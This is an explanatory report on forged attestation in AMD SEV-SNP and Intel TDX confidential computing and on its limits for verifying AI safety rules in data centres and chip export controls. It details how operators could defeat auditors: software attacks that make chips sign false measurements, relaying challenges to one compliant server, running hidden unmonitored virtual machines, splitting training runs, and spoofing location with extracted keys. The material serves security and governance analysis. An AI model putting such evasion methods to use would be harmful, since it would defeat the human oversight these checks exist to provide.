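# Forged attestation on trusted execution environments and what it means for enforcing AI safety rules in hardware

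## What an attestation report says and what a forgery is

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and its owner's software. Data is unencrypted inside the processor, but the hardware encrypts it before sending it to the memory chips, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Companies mostly use TEEs to run sensitive work on rented cloud servers. The hardware can also sign a statement for an outsider about which software the machine started. This statement is called an attestation report, and it matters more for enforcing rules than the encryption does. Several proposals for enforcing AI safety rules would have an auditor or a treaty partner act on such reports, but researchers have forged them more than once.

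Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, isolate selected pieces of an application, and the programmer has to split the application to fit. Others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software. (The hypervisor is the host software that runs many virtual machines on one server.) *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a virtual machine protected this way, called a confidential virtual machine, contains a guest operating system and everything that runs on it, so existing programs can run in it unchanged. Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode protects the code and data that a confidential virtual machine sends to a graphics processor.

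Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe AMD's design from end to end in *AMD SEV-SNP* and note that the same logic applies to Intel's TDX, mostly under different names. An ordinary hypervisor can read and change everything in the virtual machines it runs. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as hostile and blocks that access. Anyone relying on the design still has to trust AMD, the firmware on AMD's chip, the program inside the virtual machine, and whoever houses the server not to attack it physically. Asad and colleagues point out that the company housing the server usually also runs the hypervisor, so users oddly have to trust the company with the hardware while treating its hypervisor as hostile.

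A data centre operator might have to show an auditor that its servers run only an approved AI inference program (the software that loads a trained model and answers users' requests) with a monitor attached. The monitor logs requests and blocks forbidden ones. The auditor would have to take the operator's own records on trust, so each server runs the program and the monitor together in a confidential virtual machine, and the auditor relies on the chip's attestation report instead. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for public funding agencies. An appeals board would check which model, scoring rubric and prompt template handled an application, without seeing the model's weights.

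### From launch to verdict

The process starts before the auditor asks anything. The hypervisor launches the virtual machine by handing its initial contents, page by page, to the secure processor, a small separate core on the AMD chip that boots before the main cores and runs its own firmware. For each page the secure processor computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if a single bit of the input differs. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives the rule in slightly simplified form:

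new digest = Hash(old digest ‖ page ‖ page metadata)

The metadata includes the page's address, type and access permissions. Each digest also depends on the previous one, so loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses changes the final digest, which is the measurement. A hostile hypervisor can load a different program, but that program will have a different measurement.

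According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement in a typical launch covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system in memory, the kernel's command line and the starting state of the processor. It does not cover disks that the virtual machine mounts later or code that it downloads. This gap matters for the data centre because the weights of a large model sit on a disk. The approved image has to close the gap itself, for instance with a kernel that stores the hash of the right disk and rejects any block that fails to match. Intel's TDX also has four runtime registers that record components loaded after launch, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025).

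To request a report, the auditor sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The software in the virtual machine then asks the secure processor for a report and includes 64 bytes of its choosing, here a hash of the nonce together with a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. The request travels over an encrypted channel through the hypervisor, which cannot read the messages or change them without detection. The secure processor copies the 64 bytes into the report without interpreting them.

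The nonce rules out an old report, since a report that contains the nonce cannot predate it. But *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation, points out that the signature may be recent while the values it covers are much older. AMD's measurement, for example, is taken when the virtual machine launches, which may have been weeks earlier.

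The secure processor then fills in the remaining fields and signs the report with its endorsement key, a private key unique to that chip. It derives this key from the firmware version and the root seed, a secret that AMD stores at manufacture in fuses, which are bits that can be changed only once. Each firmware version therefore has its own key.

AMD provides a chain of certificates so that the auditor can verify that key. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for the endorsement key of one chip at one firmware version, and the endorsement key signs the report. The auditor downloads the chip's certificate from AMD and follows the chain up to the root. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to consult AMD's list of revoked certificates and to keep their own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network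 could otherwise supply a false root with a matching chain beneath it. Intel's chain for TDX has an extra link. An Intel-signed enclave certifies the key that signs the reports, and Intel's certificates authenticate the platform on which that enclave runs.

A valid signature shows only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip, provided the key is still secret. The auditor still has to compare the contents with its policy, which lists the measurements, firmware versions and settings it will accept. The auditor must work out the expected measurement in advance, which requires being able to rebuild the approved image byte for byte. Even a different compiler timestamp in one file will prevent a match. If the auditor takes the expected value from the operator instead, a match shows little more than that the operator supplied a value consistent with the report.

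AMD lets the auditor sign a statement of the expected measurement before launch, and the secure processor aborts the launch if the image differs. The report then includes a hash of the auditor's public key, so the auditor can check for that one value instead of keeping track of every approved image.

### What each field establishes

A simplified report from one of the servers might look like this. The values are invented, and the table omits most of the fields in AMD's format.

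| Field | Invented value | What it establishes, if the report is genuine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 7c1e…a94f | The virtual machine started from exactly the approved image | Whether the image is safe, and what happened after launch |
| Settings | Debugging off | The host cannot use the firmware's debugging commands to read the virtual machine's memory | Whether an attacker can get in through a bug in the program |
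| Firmware version | 24 (auditor's minimum: 22) | The chip signed with the key for version 24 | Whether version 24 has flaws that nobody has reported |
| Platform flags | Memory address check complete | At the last boot the firmware found no two addresses leading to the same memory cell | Whether someone has altered the hardware since |
| Caller's data | Hash of the nonce and a public key | Software in the virtual machine requested the report after the nonce arrived, and put forward this key | Whether the matching private key has stayed inside |
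| Host's data | "Rack 14, server 3" | The hypervisor supplied these words at launch | Whether the server is in rack 14 |
| Chip identifier | 5e09…d3b1 | Which chip signed | Where the chip is and who controls it |
| Signature | Valid | A key that AMD has certified signed all the other fields | Whether the chip alone has that key |

The signature covers every field, so the host's data looks as official as the rest of the report, even though it is only what the operator entered. AMD's firmware specification also lets the hypervisor choose which firmware version appears in the report. The firmware allows the host to name a version older than the one installed, but never a newer one. The host therefore can't pass an auditor's minimum-version check by overstating its version, as long as the firmware works as specified.

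The specification allows the platform to replace the chip identifier with zeros. AMD also lets cloud companies sign with an alternative key whose certificate does not identify the chip, because some of them don't want their machines to be individually identifiable. Asad and colleagues regard the two keys as equivalent evidence that genuine AMD hardware signed the report. They probably are equivalent for a customer who only wants any genuine machine, but an auditor who has to account for every server in a building needs the identifier and should refuse reports without it.

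The measurement identifies software but cannot certify how the software behaves. If the approved monitor has a hole in it, the monitor will leak even though every report is correct. If the image contains a back door, the chip will measure it along with everything else and sign the result. Bicakci makes the same distinction for grant evaluation. A report can show that the declared model and rubric processed an application, but separate audits and human reviewers have to assess the quality of the decision.

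The attestation reports discussed here are signed by a chip, but the literature also uses "attestation" in two other senses. In AI governance the word is often used more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to technical assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness, none of which appear in a chip's report. An older line of computer security research studies "software-based attestation", which needs no special hardware. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, explains that the device computes a checksum over its own attestation code and the verifier times the answer. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) cites two early schemes, Pioneer and SWATT, in which the device reads its memory in a pseudo-random order, so that tampering should delay the answer. The method assumes that nobody can make the checksum run faster and that the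 device gets no help from another machine. *ASSURED* (2018) concludes that these assumptions hold only over a direct link and that the method does not suit the Internet. It would therefore not help an auditor checking a distant data centre.

### Three kinds of forgery

A forgery is a report that passes the verifier's checks but contains false information about the machine the verifier means to check. A true report is not a forgery, even if it describes a badly written monitor or a virtual machine that someone broke into an hour after launch. Those problems can ruin an audit, but the remedy is better software. It is also not forgery when a careless auditor accepts a report with the wrong measurement.

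One way for an operator to run an unapproved program, without the monitor, and still satisfy a careful auditor is to make the chip sign a false report. The endorsement key never leaves the chip and the signature is authentic, but the report contains the approved measurement while the virtual machine runs something else. To do this, the operator has to interfere with the measuring process or with the chip's record of the result. Such an attack violates Birkholz and colleagues' requirement that the software under examination be unable to give false information to the component examining it. If the attack exploits a firmware flaw, the manufacturer can fix the flaw and raise the security version number, and auditors can then refuse reports from older versions.

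The operator can also extract the endorsement key. It then needs no confidential virtual machine, because any computer can use the key to sign a report with the measurement, settings and nonce the auditor expects. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) shows how to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. An attacker with the seed can compute that chip's endorsement key for any firmware version, including versions the machine is not running, so requiring a newer minimum version does not stop the attack. The operator might even use one compromised chip to forge reports for a whole building. All the forged reports would have the same chip identifier, so an auditor with a list of the chips would notice, but an auditor who checks only that each report comes from genuine AMD hardware would not.

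The operator can also leave the chips alone and use a genuine report for the wrong machine. It keeps one compliant server with the approved program and the monitor, and forwards every challenge from the auditor to that server, while the other servers run unapproved software. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the compliant server answers each challenge immediately. The public key in the caller's data gives partial protection. If the auditor's encrypted connection uses that key, and the private key has stayed inside the virtual machine, the connection ends in the virtual machine that the report describes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* treats this link between report and connection as a requirement separate from checking the report. But a secure connection to the compliant server doesn't show what the servers that answer the public are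 running, which is what the auditor wanted to know.

Birkholz and colleagues discuss a milder version of the problem. A company that wants only its own laptops on its network needs to know which laptops it owns, because any healthy laptop from the same manufacturer could pass a general check. The auditor likewise needs an inventory of the chips in the building. The operator's signed reports cannot provide one because they do not include servers that never send a report.

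## What AI safety rules ask of attested hardware, and who might cheat

The harm from a forged report depends on what the auditor wanted to learn from it and who gains from the lie. Anyone deciding whether to accept attestation should therefore first write down the exact claim and who would benefit if it were false. Policy proposals often skip this step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the hardware mechanisms in the literature since 2022 into 20 types, and criticizes policy authors for invoking attestation and trusted execution environments without assessing whether engineers can build what they describe or which attacker it would have to withstand.

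For the data centre, the claim might be that from January to March, every AI chip in the building ran only the approved inference program, with the monitor switched on. The operator is the party who might falsify it. A single attestation report can't support nearly so broad a claim, since it covers one virtual machine and describes how that machine started.

### What the proposals want proved

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) contains the proposal closest to the data centre example. Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's view. In this scheme, the operator declares the time and server of each workload, along with hashes of the model, input and output. The auditor must then establish that the declarations are true,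 that the declared work follows the policy, and that the operator has left nothing out.

Attestation helps check that the operator's declarations are true and that it follows the policy. If the approved image contains the logging code and safety filters, and the measurement matches, then the operator launched them. But the image also has to force them to run, because a feature flag or environment variable that the measurement doesn't cover could switch them off. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps when it audited WhatsApp's design for private AI.

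Attestation does much less to show that nothing is missing. The hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine on the same server, with a different model and no monitor, and neither virtual machine can see the other. The compliant one goes on producing genuine reports. Gloria Z estimates how little diversion it would take. Suppose the building holds 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, and the operator diverts 1% of that capacity:

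10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

MIRI's proposed treaty sets its strict training threshold at 10²⁴ operations. Real training jobs don't keep chips at full speed, so the hidden run would take longer than an estimate that assumes full speed. Even so, an auditor who could account for 99% of the computing in the building might miss a prohibited training run within the year.

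A limit on training compute raises a related problem, because the limit applies to the total and each report covers only part of it. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model from RAND in which a developer disguises the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate runs of 10²² each. If the developer attested every run, all 58 reports could be genuine.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware that could keep such totals. The design, called flexHEG, puts each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, reads the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and signs claims about them. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can also exchange authenticated messages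 and add up the work done across many chips. They could then release only the conclusion, for instance that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, or that nobody has ever used a particular set of chips to train a model above the limit. Nvidia's H100, a data centre GPU, already has counters for the operations it performs. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a limit, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

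Some rules would also make large computations depend on a valid licence, which the guarantee processor could check. Others are concerned only with where a chip is, usually to stop buyers from passing it on to a country under export controls. Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari summarises, would set up several dozen trusted servers around the world as landmarks, at a cost of under a million dollars over several years. A landmark sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

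distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the computer holding the chip's signing key is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, that computer can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. Relaying the challenge to a distant chip only delays the reply. But an owner who has extracted the key from the chip can load it onto a cheap computer in Singapore and run the chip in Beijing. A forger can therefore defeat a location rule, even though the rule doesn't depend on what software the chip runs.

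### Reports that inform and chips that refuse

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for a "pause button" for large training runs and uses taxes to explain the difference between verification and enforcement. An employer who withholds tax from wages enforces the rule in advance, while an inspector who goes through last year's accounts verifies compliance afterwards. Hardware verification gives an auditor a report, which a person or institution then has to act on. Under hardware enforcement, the chip itself stops or slows down when a condition fails.

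The owner of a FlexHEG chip could use its guarantee processor only to support claims, or the processor's firmware could hold a set of rules and block work that breaks them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the firmware might also block the chip if the owner has not installed an update for, say, three months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists a cap on the computing power available to any workload without attestation, which would combine the two approaches.

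Verification through attestation and enforcement through licence checks depend on different keys. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that a chip needs only a public key to check signatures, as it does when it refuses unsigned firmware. The owner may read that key but must not be able to replace it. A chip that attests has to keep a private key secret. Because a licence check can rely on a public key alone, it could still work after a theft of secrets that made attestation worthless. The owner would still have to defeat the check on every chip it wanted to use without a licence.

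Existing TEEs already allow a limited kind of enforcement. A model developer can encrypt a model's weights and release the decryption key only to a virtual machine whose attestation report passes. But an operator who forges the report can copy the weights immediately, and nobody can get them back. If the report only informs an auditor, a later inspection may still expose the forgery. Auditors should therefore record the consequences of a false report alongside the claim being attested and who might forge it.

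Enforcement meets more political resistance than verification. A chip that can be disabled from abroad gives power to the few countries that produce advanced chips, and Ansari expects importing countries to refuse it. Petrie and colleagues themselves doubt that fully automatic on-chip compliance checks are feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

### The tenant's attacker and the auditor's

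Vendors developed confidential computing for customers who rent servers. A hospital that moves patient records to a rented machine, for example, wants to keep them from the host's software and administrators, so it acts as the verifier and treats the host as the suspect. The host might, in Gloria Z's phrase, want to "cut corners commercially", but its business depends on trust, so it has little reason to take its own servers apart to steal a customer's data. A rogue employee might try, but would have to get past cameras and locked cages.

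Vendors of trusted execution environments generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Ansari cites. Nvidia built the H100's protections for clouds with many tenants, and they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", according to RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), which Ansari quotes. AMD's design also relies on whoever houses the server not to attack it physically.

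In the data centre example, the auditor suspects the party that houses the server. The operator owns the cameras and the cages, and it chooses which of the manufacturer's signed firmware versions each server starts with. It can also buy more machines of the same model and practise on them for months. The limits of the design therefore look quite different to a tenant and to an auditor:

| What the design leaves uncovered | Why a cloud tenant can often accept it | What it means for the auditor |
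|---|---|---|
| Physical attacks on the server | The host has little to gain, and cameras and cages deter its staff | The operator controls the building and gains from a forged report |
| Leaks through timing, power use or shared parts of the processor | The tenant can limit what it stores there and wait for patches | A leaked prompt leaves the audit intact, but a leaked signing key allows forgery |
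| Faults in the program inside the virtual machine | The tenant chose the program and can repair it | The operator may have put the fault there on purpose |
| Other virtual machines on the same server | The tenant doesn't care what else the host runs | A second virtual machine without the monitor defeats the rule |
| Misconduct by the manufacturer | The manufacturer has little interest in one tenant's data | The operator's government may have influence over the manufacturer |

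The exclusion of physical attacks matters most here, because the auditor has to assume that the hardware resists them. Gloria Z regards extracting keys by tapping the connection between processor and memory as "relatively low-hanging fruit in an international treaty scenario". Rival states would also have to take misconduct by the manufacturer seriously, though it is a remote worry for a domestic regulator. AMD, Intel and Nvidia each certify the keys of their own chips, and anyone who can get a key certified can sign a report about any software without owning a chip. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely on manufacturers all headquartered in one country.

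Ansari divides potential cheats into three tiers. He expects companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties to look mostly for weaknesses in firmware and software, and says existing protections could in principle stop them. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also measure a chip's power consumption to recover keys, or disturb its voltage at the right moment to make a check fail. States have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it, and might tamper with a whole production run at the factory. Ansari places physical attacks beyond the reach of ordinary companies, which looks too optimistic for attestation, because researchers have forged reports with equipment that a data centre operator can easily afford, at about $50 to $1,000.

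Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as cheating costs companies and smaller groups more than complying, and a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards. Part of the argument is that laboratory attacks don't scale, because even a state could hardly open and rewire thousands of chips one by one.

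This argument is persuasive for off-switches and licences, where the cheat has to alter every chip, but weaker for attestation, where one extracted key may be enough for a whole building. Not every attack leaves evidence, either. Shen and Qin's attack needs only software, so an inspector who later opened the server might find nothing wrong.

### Using today's hardware or waiting for better

Gloria Z makes the best case for starting with the TEEs that companies already sell. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil have published designs for AI services that run in confidential virtual machines, to show users that the companies cannot read their conversations. The user's app checks an attestation report before it sends anything. An auditor could make nearly the same check to examine how the service handles data without seeing the data. Regulators could then write "a verification checklist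 on top of existing infrastructure" instead of forcing companies to build a separate compliance system.

The privacy argument is strong because a regulator can enforce a safety rule without reading anyone's messages if the approved program filters dangerous requests and logs only summaries. Purely mathematical methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, could offer a similar assurance without trusting the chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove which model produced an answer while keeping the model secret, but it slows inference by several orders of magnitude. Gloria Z calls the security issues with TEEs "numerous and fixable" and expects years of hostile testing and more open chip designs to gradually reduce them.

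An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues for purpose-built hardware instead. It says that the present AI technology stack "does not provide trustworthy, privacy-preserving verification mechanisms" and recommends a three-year public research programme, costing around $30 million, to build a prototype that works in a realistic setting. Industry would then turn the prototype into products. The essay recommends the flexHEG design and refers to the flexHEG report as its author's own, so it should not count as independent support for Petrie and colleagues. Because the adversary might be a state, they want a fully open design that every party can inspect, in an enclosure "robust to tampering even from state-level adversaries". They say they are confident that some variant is feasible, but admit that early versions "may need to compromise on security".

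The two sides disagree most directly about what the market will supply. Gloria Z expects companies to solve many of the problems because private AI services are profitable. The IFP essay says companies are unlikely to develop the necessary hardware on their own, and even less likely to do it in time. For the data centre example, the IFP essay seems right. Although customers will pay for a chip that protects them from the host, few owners will pay extra for one that protects other people from the owner. Gloria Z partly concedes this, writing that a company gains little from making its service robust against extreme adversaries. Petrie and colleagues expect export controls to create some of the missing demand, since a chip that can prove its location and configuration may be easier to sell abroad.

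Waiting would also leave regulators without enforcement mechanisms on the chips that companies install in the meantime. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began in January 2027, coverage would become widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari adds that the plan depends on a few firms continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, which may stop being true over roughly the same period.

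A regulator could also do both, and Petrie and colleagues describe today's confidential computing as a step toward flexHEG. The risk is that regulators write a rule for flexHEG hardware but end up accepting reports from today's hardware because no others are available.

### What exists and what the law requires at the end of 2026

Confidential virtual machines are sold commercially, and Nvidia's H100 can produce its own attestation reports. It is less clear whether confidential computing supports frontier models, which don't fit on one GPU. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that it did not yet work across several GPUs at once, and that Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation. Ansari repeated the limitation a year later but cited that same 2025 report, so the claim may well be out of date. An auditor should check whether the limitation applies to the particular product.

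Schemes that go beyond attesting a single machine are still experimental. Gloria Z notes that researchers have tried protocols for verifying AI workloads with a small model inside a processor's enclave, and that the protocols still need testing with frontier models in production. Ansari considers location checks based on signal delay to be near-term engineering, but says research and development is still needed for training-compute counters, flexHEG, on-chip off-switches, and any attestation of AI workloads that must withstand a determined adversary.

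Existing AI law requires little of this. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The UK relies on voluntary agreements with developers. All three approaches depended on figures that developers supply, and Ansari found that none included an independent technical way to check them.

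The United States is closer to legally requiring chips to verify their location. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. According to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require "location verification, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the bill new urgency.

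In November, supporters in both parties pushed to attach the bill to the annual defence act (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to release the final text and vote on it, though it has passed a defence act every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is looser than the 2025 wording. It might allow a chipmaker to comply through records and inspections, without any signed statement from the chip.

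The bill is a verification law. Its 2025 text stated that it may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a block on working outside a permitted area). CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page that argues for the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the clause the page quotes only declines to require them. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which opposes the bill, calls even location checks unreliable and ineffective at scale. It compares them with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip with a deliberate back door, in which an AT&T researcher found a major flaw.

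Eastland writes that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia changed its position on 30 November, shortly before its chief executive had to testify in Congress. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to verify where its chips are. These "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, must install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the requirement covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties for noncompliance.

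Fleet Intelligence estimates a GPU's location from network delays and the data the GPU reports about itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The customer installs the software on its own servers. A customer that smuggles chips therefore controls the machines that run the check, so the physical inspections matter.

Neither the bill nor Nvidia's requirement would let the auditor see what the data centre's chips are running. A chip's location does not even show who uses it. Chinese developers have rented restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department had to issue a separate interim rule on 16 November to address that. Reliable location records could still help supply the chip inventory the auditor needs.

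## When the chip signs a false report

An operator who hasn't stolen the chip's signing key can still obtain a false report by changing the data the chip signs. AMD's secure processor stores the measurement at launch and copies it into every report it signs later. If the operator can change the stored value before the chip signs a report, that report will contain a false measurement with a valid signature.

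Researchers at ETH Zurich have published three ways to make AMD servers sign false reports using software alone. A joint review by Google and Intel found a related flaw in Intel's TDX. AMD and Intel have released fixes for all four, so an auditor mainly needs to know how to tell whether a server has the fixes and how long they are likely to last.

### The launch record and the table that protects it

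The secure processor keeps the measurement in a launch record, a page of memory that it sets aside for each confidential virtual machine (AMD calls it the guest context page). The record also contains the settings chosen at launch, including whether the host may use the debugging commands. The record is in the server's ordinary memory, and the secure processor encrypts it with a key that it does not share and that it replaces at every boot.

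Encryption hides the record from the host but does not detect changes to it. The operator could launch the approved image once, save the encrypted measurement from its record, and later copy that ciphertext into the record of an unapproved virtual machine. The secure processor would decrypt it and get the approved measurement. Only the page-ownership table prevents this, by blocking the host from writing to that page.

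In SEV-ES, the version before SEV-SNP, encryption did not stop the hypervisor from swapping a program's memory pages. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes a program that keeps its password check on one page and, on another, a function that always returns zero, which the program treats as a successful login. The hypervisor can't read either page, but it controls which physical page each address maps to, so it can swap the two and make every login succeed. AMD added the page-ownership table in SEV-SNP to prevent such swaps. The table records who owns each physical page and the address where the owner expects to find it. When software tries to write to memory, the processor checks the table and blocks the write if the entry doesn't match.

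Each entry takes up 16 bytes and covers a page of 4 KiB (about 4,000 bytes). For a server with 4 TiB of memory, the table therefore needs

4 TiB ÷ 4 KiB per page × 16 bytes per page = 16 GiB

That is far too much to keep inside the processor, so AMD stores the table in ordinary memory as well. Some of the table's entries cover the pages that hold the table itself and block the host from writing to them. This works well once the table is complete, but while the secure processor is still filling it in, those entries don't exist yet.

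AMD tried to cover this interval with two temporary barriers, one in the main processor cores and one at the memory controller. Schlüter and Shinde found that the main cores, where the hypervisor runs, could still write to parts of the table during setup. Corrupting a single entry was enough to undo the rest of the protection. The researchers named the flaw RMPocalypse and confirmed it on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the three generations of AMD server processors that support SEV-SNP. They used it to forge attestation reports, switch on debugging, insert code into protected virtual machines and return them to an earlier state. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack succeeded 100% of the time and that AMD described the flaw as a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first.

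### Fabricked and the writes that never arrived

Fabricked targets the same setup step without tampering with those barriers. The parts of an AMD server processor exchange data over an on-chip network called Infinity Fabric, which uses the address of each request to route it to memory or to a device such as a network card. The secure processor sets the routes to memory. The boot firmware sets the routes to devices, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. AMD's design treats this firmware as untrusted, and SEV-SNP does not check who wrote it. Once the firmware has set the routes, it is supposed to request that the secure processor lock them.

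*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, USENIX Security 2026) removed that request from the boot firmware. The secure processor did not check whether the routes were locked, so SEV-SNP started normally and the hypervisor could still change them. The hypervisor redirected the page-ownership table's addresses to a location where no device would respond, and the network silently discarded everything the secure processor wrote there. Setup finished without an error, but the table in memory was still the one the hypervisor had left. The hypervisor could then give itself permission to write to the table and, by changing the table, to any launch record.

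The redirection should not have worked even with unlocked routes. The secure processor labels these writes as meant for memory, and when the main cores send a request for memory, the network ignores any device route covering the same address. But the network applied device routes first to requests from the secure processor. Schlüter and colleagues could not determine whether this was a hardware bug, a label lost along the way or intended behaviour. The secure processor also checked that the table did not overlap any device, but its map did not reflect the hypervisor's later changes.

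The researchers forged the measurement on every attempt. They tested only one processor, a 16-core EPYC 9135 of the Zen 5 generation, because they had no suitable motherboard for older processors. They chose not to try the attack on rented cloud servers because a faulty firmware image might have ruined the machine. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, but not physical access.

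The attack requires control of the boot firmware, which some motherboards restrict by accepting only firmware signed by their maker. But those checks are separate from SEV-SNP, and an attestation report does not show whether a board has them. The operator in the data centre example chooses its own boards, so it could pick ones without the checks. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud companies often use custom boards.

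AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing check for the lock and lists firmware that fixes it. The bulletin says the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products", but its table also includes fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4, so an auditor should require the update on all three. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* say that Google has applied the fix and customers need to do nothing. That is enough for a tenant who trusts Google, but an auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the host.

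### BREAKFAST and the misused secure processor

The BREAKFAST attack works without any change to the boot firmware. In *BREAKFAST*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde call it a confused deputy attack, in which someone without the necessary rights tricks a more privileged program into acting for them.

AMD's on-chip network ranks the source of each request from 0, the most trusted, to 7. The secure processor has rank 0 and the hypervisor has rank 7, so some of the chip's internal control units reject writes from the hypervisor. But the hypervisor can choose the address at which such a unit appears. It can also have the secure processor copy data into a virtual machine's memory, which is a normal service. If the hypervisor gives the control unit the same address as the copy's destination, the secure processor's check that it is writing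 to ordinary memory still passes. The network then delivers the write to the control unit with the secure processor's rank.

Giersfeld and colleagues used these writes to switch off the rule that keeps attached devices out of protected memory. An ordinary graphics card under the host's control could then replace the measurement in a launch record. They demonstrated the whole attack on a Zen 4 processor (EPYC 9124) and a Zen 5 processor (EPYC 9135). Switching off the rule took about 133 milliseconds, and the host has to do it only once after each boot. Replacing the measurement succeeded in all 100,000 attempts, taking 1.1 milliseconds on average and 2.1 at most.

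The host doesn't have to act quickly, because a virtual machine's request for a report passes through the hypervisor, which can delay the request until the false measurement is in place.

The same access also lets the operator switch on debugging after launch. The debugging setting is a single encrypted bit, and the host cannot choose what it will decrypt to. It can only alter the ciphertext and see what comes out, which gives it an even chance each time. On average it should therefore need

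1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 attempts

Over 100,000 runs, Giersfeld and colleagues needed an average of 2.04 attempts. The longest run took 18 attempts and 25 milliseconds. With debugging on, the host can read and rewrite everything in the virtual machine, then restore the original setting. An operator could therefore launch the approved program, obtain a true report, and disable the monitor a moment later.

In all three AMD attacks, a forged report would have passed every check the auditor could make. It had a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the approved measurement, and it showed debugging as off. It could also show the newest firmware version, because AMD had not yet fixed the flaws. No field in the report covers the boot firmware or the routes inside the chip. The public key in the caller's data would not have helped either, because the unapproved program requested the report and put its own key in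 it. A connection secured with that key would have connected the auditor to the unapproved program.

### A similar flaw in Intel's TDX

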